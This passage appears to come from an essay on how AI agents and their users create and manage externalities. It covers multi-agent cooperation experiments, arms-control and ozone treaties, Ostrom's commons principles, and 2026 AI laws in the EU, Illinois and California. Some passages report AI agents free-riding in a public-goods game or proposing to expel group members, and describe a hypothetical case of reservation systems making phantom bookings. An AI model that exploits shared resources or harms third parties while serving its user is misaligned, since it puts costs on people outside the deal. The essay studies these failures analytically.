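One of Shahidi and colleagues' examples is already in use. AI agents visit websites in large numbers, and the sites' owners pay for the extra traffic. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, introduced a feature that lets owners charge agents for each visit. This is close to what Coase had in mind, since it puts a price on a cost that owners used to bear themselves. But it works only if owners can turn away agents that don't pay.

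### Mediating disputes and checking promises

AI might also help people discover that they disagree less than they thought. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Group members wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements that might express a shared view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the draft likely to win a vote. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

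Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator. More importantly, the participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement. Ames and Birch, the two AI developers, could both endorse a statement in favour of testing, but doing so could change what they do only in the assurance game.

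*AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediating at an earlier stage, when people design their agents, and illustrates this with agents that bargain automatically.

AI could help in the prisoner's dilemma by checking whether people keep their promises. Ames gains 1 if it secretly ships without testing while Birch tests, but it loses 2 in the next round if Birch finds out and both then skip their tests. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, Ames gains 0.2 on average by cheating. If AI raises that chance to 60 per cent, Ames loses 0.2 on average, so it has reason to keep its promise even without a court to enforce it. This works only if the two expect to meet again and Birch can see enough of Ames's work. Seeing enough is much harder when the parties are rival states guarding military secrets.

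### How AI agents share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can manage shared resources by themselves. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, so each agent can safely take 10 tons from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is lost.

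The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs across the lake and two similar settings. Most of the other models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When the researchers added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33 per cent. These models are now old, and many of the failures seem to have come from poor foresight, since even a selfish agent that planned well would want fish next month.

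Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let eight newer models make laws for the lake. Agents wrote rules as short computer programs and voted on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent.

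The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named who would be expelled. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents voted to share it out. In this simulation, the agents governed themselves better when they had something to share than when they had to decide who would lose.

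### When agents can leave the cost to others

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested seven agents at a time in a game that resembles the neighbours' problem. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, each token an agent put in returned about 0.23 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

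| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The model o1-mini, trained to reason before answering, correctly identified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff, but its groups earned 39.8 tokens per agent each round, compared with 46.8 for Llama's groups. Reasoning didn't always lead to low contributions, since o3-mini at its medium setting gave about half its tokens and never gave 5 or fewer. People in an earlier version of the game contributed about as much as Llama, but they relied mostly on punishment, while all the models favoured rewards.

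The instructions did not give these agents a goal, so the results show how the models behaved by default. A rational user would give an agent one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They then added arrangements that put cooperation in each agent's own interest. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most points.

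| What the researchers added | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation: a new partner each round, with a visible record | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repetition: the same partners each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation: agents can let a neutral program choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts: agents can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

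This is good evidence that selfish users with capable AI can cooperate. The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves, and they mostly justified their choices by their own interests. But without such arrangements, selection made matters worse because the more cooperative agents lost out.

The experiment also made bargaining easier than it usually is. Only two or three agents played at a time, far fewer than the 1,000 neighbours. All of them knew what everyone stood to gain, so none had secrets like Ivan's and Mei's. Software carried out every contract, so no agent could refuse to pay as the customer does. The weak result for reputation matters too, because an agent on the internet may deal with a stranger only once.

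Larger groups do seem to find cooperation harder. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested strategies from three models in populations of up to hundreds of agents. When successful strategies spread, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs, in all three games. Selection between groups of four partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

Some agents cooperate even when they shouldn't. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents each had 40 units and could contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund missed a target of 120, they all risked losing whatever they had kept. A fair share was 20, so meeting the target was worthwhile for the group only if the risk of disaster was above 50 per cent. Most models contributed roughly their fair share whatever the risk, even when there was none. Users might welcome this in a real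 emergency, but they would have reason to replace an agent that gave away half their money when there was no risk.

### Whether more capable AI will learn to cooperate

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that more capable AI won't solve these problems if developers keep training it as they do now. They mostly train and test a system against fixed data, as if nothing would respond to it. After release, the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others change their behaviour and the pattern disappears.

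The paper describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, yet hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty.

The paper argues that a more capable system might still fail to predict all this in advance, because nobody has data on how the world will react to a system that has never existed, and others may change their plans once they know a system is predicting them. Even a perfect prediction would not give the system the right to decide for everyone else.

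The paper also considers the opposing view that competition will favour cooperative AI, because users and regulators will abandon systems that nobody can work with. It answers that competition rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with partners who can be identified and punished. Tewolde and colleagues' results partly support both sides, since selection made cooperation nearly universal when special arrangements were in place but destroyed it otherwise. The models that cooperated were trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that the missing arrangements were a bigger obstacle than the training. If so, a restaurant could do more about phantom bookings by charging a deposit than by waiting for a differently trained AI.

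### Cooperation against outsiders

People can also cooperate in ways that harm others, as sellers do when their pricing algorithms keep prices high. Researchers who measure only the players' gains in an experiment would count such cooperation as a success.

Suppose two sellers can gain 500 each by agreeing on a higher price that costs 1,000 customers 2 each. The customers lose 2,000 in total, so in principle they could pay the sellers to drop the agreement. But the sellers only have to agree with each other, while the customers face the same problem as the data centre's neighbours. AI that makes all bargaining easier may therefore help small groups of sellers before it helps large groups of customers. Krier expects AI to let 10,000 residents form a coalition against a polluter instantly. The residents would then have no trouble finding each other, but if they had to raise money, each would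 still prefer the others to pay.

### Who holds the rights and who enforces the deals

The data centre's neighbours could avoid most of this trouble if the law gave each of them a right to quiet. The owner would then need to buy 1,000 consents, at 10 or more each, or pay 4,000 for soundproofing. It would choose soundproofing, and nobody would need to negotiate. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbours have to raise the 4,000 themselves and will probably fail. The starting right therefore determines whether the noise stops, whereas in the Coase theorem it affects only who pays.

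AI agents can't settle who holds a right by bargaining, because they need to know that before they can bargain over it. Krier agrees and calls the initial allocation a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. He points out that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because he needs the cash. Even if bargaining were easy, then, the result would depend on who was rich to begin with.

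Deals also need enforcement. Software can hold a payment until both sides have done their part, which may be enough for a lorry's fee, and Krier accepts that a court must deal with a company that refuses to pay. If firms in the layoff model voluntarily agreed to automate less, they would be tempted to leave the agreement, even if AI had made it easy to negotiate. Rival states have no court above them, and no sum held by software would make up for a surprise attack. Krier also excludes harms such as a deliberately released pathogen, since someone who wants to cause a pandemic doesn't want a deal. He would have the state forbid such acts outright.

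A government that assigns rights, runs courts and bans some uses of AI is doing more than using its own tools rationally, so the claim that rational use is enough doesn't cover this work just by counting governments among the users. In a city with settled property law and working courts, AI agents could bargain under the existing rules. But nobody has yet settled many of the rights that AI has made valuable, such as a company's right to train a model on answers that programmers wrote for each other, and agents can't trade those rights until someone does.

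## What governance can add, and how it fails

A government can settle rights that AI agents can't, and it can also tax, fine, forbid and pay for things, but all of this costs something. The automated sales messages earn a firm 4 and do 7 worth of harm, so stopping them makes society better off by 3. Society still gains 2 if a regulator spends 1 on stopping them, but it loses 2 if the regulator spends 5, even though the harm has gone. An externality therefore justifies a remedy only if the remedy's full cost, including any benefits it prevents, is less than the harm it removes.

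### Whether an institution fits the problem

Dafoe suggests starting with the externality and asking whether any institution is suited to deal with it. The table applies his six questions to a domestic case and an international one.

| Does an institution have... | Crashes involving self-driving cars | A race between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| the right territory? | Yes, a national road-safety agency | No, nobody has authority over all the racers |
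| the right issue? | Yes, it already handles dangerous cars | Partly, as arms treaties cover only certain weapons |
| the right people? | Mostly, since road users are also voters | No, most people at risk live elsewhere |
| technical knowledge? | Partly, as it must learn to test software | Partly, but rivals keep their best systems secret |
| the ability to organise and act? | Yes, it has run recalls for decades | Little, because any member can walk away |
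| influence over behaviour? | Yes, it can fine carmakers | Very little against a great power |

The road-safety agency already works, but it would need to add new methods, such as testing cars in simulators and studying crash statistics from whole fleets. It would also have to prepare for a hacker taking over thousands of cars at once.

The same agency is badly suited to a harm that involves no crash. Adam Millard-Ball, a transport researcher, estimated in 2019 that a self-driving car could circle the streets for about 50 cents an hour, less than most city-centre parking costs. In his simulation, 2,000 such cars slowed traffic in central San Francisco to under two miles an hour, even though every car drove safely and every owner saved money. A city could solve this by charging for road use, but introducing a charge can take years. In 2019, New York State approved a charge for driving in central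 Manhattan, and drivers began paying it in January 2025.

A remedy would be very valuable in the international case. Dafoe describes a simple bidding model in which two rational governments race for a prize that would improve their position as much as a nuclear war would worsen it. They might accept up to a 33 per cent risk of such a war. Real leaders might accept even more, because they can be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake. But existing institutions are least suited to this case, and Dafoe expects governance to be hardest where a problem is far from anything they can handle.

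### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | A harm it suits | A harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | A harm someone can measure | Traffic from empty cars | Less variety in what people write |
| Liability | A traceable cause and a defendant who can pay | Wrong advice from a medical chatbot | Questions nobody posted on Stack Overflow |
| Standards and audits | Conduct an outsider can observe | Skipped safety tests | Many sound hiring tools with the same blind spot |
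| Competition law | An agreement or a dominant firm | Landlords pooling confidential rents | Separate programs that learn not to undercut each other |
| Public provision | Money and knowledge of what to buy | Too little safety research | A race for military advantage |
| Treaty | Verification and credible penalties | Damage to the ozone layer | Secret military software |

A tax can be too low or too high. If the government underestimates the harm from each sales message as 3 and sets the tax at 3, the firm still gains 1 per message and keeps sending them. If the harm is 3 but the tax is 7, the firm stops sending messages that were worth more than the harm they did. In the layoff model, the right tax on automation becomes a subsidy if displaced workers find better-paid jobs.

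A court can assess a harm after it happens, but it needs to know who caused it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. A patient harmed by the chatbot's false advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law has not settled whether the American developer owes her anything. Compensation for the largest harms may also exceed what any company can pay.

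Tran draws on nuclear power, where international conventions make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and governments sometimes cover losses that private insurers won't. A fund for AI based on these arrangements could compensate victims without a long search for the company at fault. But if every developer paid the same amount into it, a careless one would save money on precautions and share the cost of its accidents with the rest. Contributions would therefore have to rise with each developer's risk, which someone would have to measure.

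Audits have a different weakness because auditors want to be hired again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit is harder to check than a pollution audit, so it matters even more who pays for it.

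Competition law can stop firms from using AI to raise prices together, but it can also stop them from agreeing to be careful. Breaking up large AI companies would give customers more choice, but in some models of an AI race it would also make each developer less cautious.

Governments are well suited to providing public goods such as safety research, which they could pay for and publish. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government that publishes all of it may help a rival's army.

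### Two treaties and what became of them

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were destroying the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Any country could have kept making them and still benefited from the ozone that others saved, which might have undermined the agreement, but the United States had reason to act even alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion if no other country joined, or $3.6 trillion if others did.

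Countries with less to gain needed more persuading. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years and later helped to pay for their new equipment. The more countries joined, the more trade an outsider lost. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air, and in 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

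The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 imposed no trade penalties and offered no substitute for the missile defences it limited. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it because each expected that it would otherwise spend a fortune on defences that the other could overwhelm with more missiles. Satellites could also photograph the huge radars that such defences required. In 1983 the United States spotted one by satellite, under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it.

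The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States openly withdrew, not because either side cheated in secret. By 2001 the American government was more worried about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea, so it gave the required six months' notice and left. Russia objected but couldn't impose a penalty large enough to change the decision. Verification can show a state that its rival is keeping a promise, but it doesn't give the rival a reason to keep that promise once its interests have changed.

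A treaty to limit military AI would look more like the second of these than the first. Dafoe says that such a treaty needs agreement on which actions are too risky, a way to see whether states comply, and incentives strong enough to make them comply. Each is harder to achieve for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Dangerous AI is difficult to separate from useful AI, and far more organisations can build it. A country with 300 nuclear warheads gains little from one more, but each advance in AI may bring a further advantage, so there may never be a point at which a country can stop without giving up much. An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival might also show that rival where to attack.

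Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to CFCs. Few companies can make them, inspectors can count them, and countries could refuse to sell them to states that stay outside an agreement. But hospitals and armies use the same chips, and the new US–China dialogue has not produced any limit for inspectors to check.

### Governing a commons without a state

Groups other than governments can also make and enforce rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fishing grounds, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Everyone could check this by counting cows, without working out the ideal size of the herd. The pasture lasted for centuries, contrary to what Garrett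 Hardin's account of the commons would suggest.

Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and she identified eight conditions common among those that lasted. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the eight conditions. Leading AI developers meet few of these conditions.

| Ostrom's condition | Do leading AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly: few can train the best models, but others keep entering |
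| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly: companies write their own safety rules |
| People affected by the rules can help to change them | No: outsiders bear much of the risk and have no vote |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Barely: outside evaluators are only beginning |
| Penalties that start small and increase | No: developers can't fine one another |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No: they mostly have courts and public arguments |
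| A government that accepts the group's right to make rules | Partly: competition law may forbid some agreements |
| Local groups that fit into larger ones | Not yet: company, national and international rules barely connect |

The villagers of Törbel also had to live with each other, and an overgrazed pasture would have hurt all of them. But an AI developer may be able to sell its shares and leave other people to deal with the result.

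Smaller groups of AI users come closer to meeting Ostrom's conditions. In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the moderators of Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because so many looked convincing but were wrong. They could see what people posted, delete banned answers and suspend anyone who kept posting them. The ban protected the site from bad answers, but it could not bring back people who had stopped asking questions, because a community can punish its members more easily than it can make outsiders contribute.

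### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than the systemic view does. Under the Act, the term means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code that helps developers comply lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

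Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result.

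These powers are mainly aimed at dangerous tools, but large enough fines could also end the prisoner's dilemma between developers like Ames and Birch. The powers do much less to change users' incentives. The Act will also require developers of hiring and credit software to meet separate standards from December 2027, but five lenders could each use a compliant model and still reject the same creditworthy applicants.

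The newest EU rules also cover how tools are designed. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer breaks the law only if its system is intended to produce such material, or if that result is foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

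In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, a law for the largest AI developers. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. Most of these duties begin in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

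Illinois's SB 315 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines in virtually the same way as California's 2025 law on advanced AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a thousand firms each laid off a few dozen people, no single incident would meet this test, however large the total loss.

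Like the EU's fines, the Illinois penalties apply to every large developer, so they could in principle discourage them all from cutting corners. But the penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The law also gives private citizens no new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Developers may worry more about publicity than the fine, since redacted summaries of the audits will be public.

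In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI system complies with state law, and they may not have a financial interest that would affect their judgement. An executive order later brought some deadlines forward by about a year. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that the laws don't require anyone to have an audit, though an audit can help a company limit its liability. The laws make safe tools easier to recognise, which could help careful developers win customers, but they don't change other incentives.

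Another California law, AB 325, comes much closer to addressing the problem of users who affect each other. Since January 2026, it has made it illegal to use or supply a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. The law covers the relationship between sellers, even if the algorithm works perfectly. It would still not cover sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

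Six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint the teams and auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

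The accord is mostly about faulty tools. Its regular meetings and outside audits could also reassure rivals in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would not stop a company from breaking its promise.

### How regulators fail

Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the Act's strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build up its capacity to check them. More staff would help with questions about a single model, such as whether it can assist a hacker, but would help less with questions about a whole market, because even the companies may not know how their products interact.

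Companies can also capture a regulator and use it against their competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states. From 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, it let no new company join the major airlines, and passengers paid more as a result. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, it seems unlikely to keep small rivals out, because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The danger would grow if lawmakers lowered the threshold or if audits became a condition of selling to large customers.

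Rules can also come too early or too late. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, applies David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma to AI. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harm it could do. By the time the harm is clear, control is slow and expensive. The EU has had trouble with both sides of this dilemma. It agreed its rules for high-risk systems in 2024, then postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. An expiry date makes a law easier to reverse, but dismissing a society's human experts is harder to undo.

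Different governments may also write rules that conflict. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Conflicting rules raise costs without making anyone safer. But separate laws let governments learn from each other's mistakes, and similar laws can affect developers well beyond the places that pass them. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. Developers may therefore find it simplest to follow these states' rules everywhere.

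A global institution could avoid such conflicts, but it would also pose the greatest danger if it went wrong. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union refused to trust it. Dafoe thinks that escaping the worst risks of great-power competition may eventually require strong global institutions, but he accepts that too much central power could end in global totalitarianism. People can flee an oppressive country, and its neighbours may outperform it, but neither could happen under a world government.

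A body with narrower powers would be safer. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it has no army and must leave punishment to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. These limits make the agency of little use to a tyrant, but also weak against a great power.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some people would rather make society resilient to harm from AI than restrict the technology. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that restrictions are brittle. A ban on a dangerous model has to stop everyone who might build or leak it, whereas better computer security helps protect a hospital whichever model an attacker uses. Regulators can also fix a weakness without predicting who will exploit it.

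Stock exchanges already protect themselves in this way. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which pause all trading when prices fall too far. Nobody has to inspect each fund's algorithm or decide which one is at fault. Circuit breakers paused trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

Resilience measures can also fail because of how users respond to them. China introduced its own circuit breakers on 4 January 2016, which paused trading briefly after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market early after a 7 per cent fall. These limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market shut. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme.

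Suppose an AI system may do 100 worth of harm, with probability *p*. A ban costs 30 in lost benefits and prevents the harm completely. Resilience measures cost 10 and halve it. The expected costs are:

- do nothing: 100*p*
- build resilience: 10 + 50*p*
- ban the system: 30

Doing nothing is best if *p* is below 20 per cent, resilience is best between 20 and 40 per cent, and the ban is best above that. If the ban works only half the time because some countries ignore it, its expected loss rises to 30 + 50*p*, and resilience is better than the ban at every probability. A poorly enforced restriction can therefore be worse than a modest defence, even when the danger is serious.

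The example favours resilience partly because it assumes that society survives the harm and can recover. Halving the damage is worth much less if the remaining half is enough to end a civilisation. Firms and individuals who look after their own interests will also provide too little resilience, because spare hospital capacity, cash reserves and independent experts cost money and mostly benefit people other than those who pay for them. A government that chooses resilience over restriction still has to pay for these things or require them.
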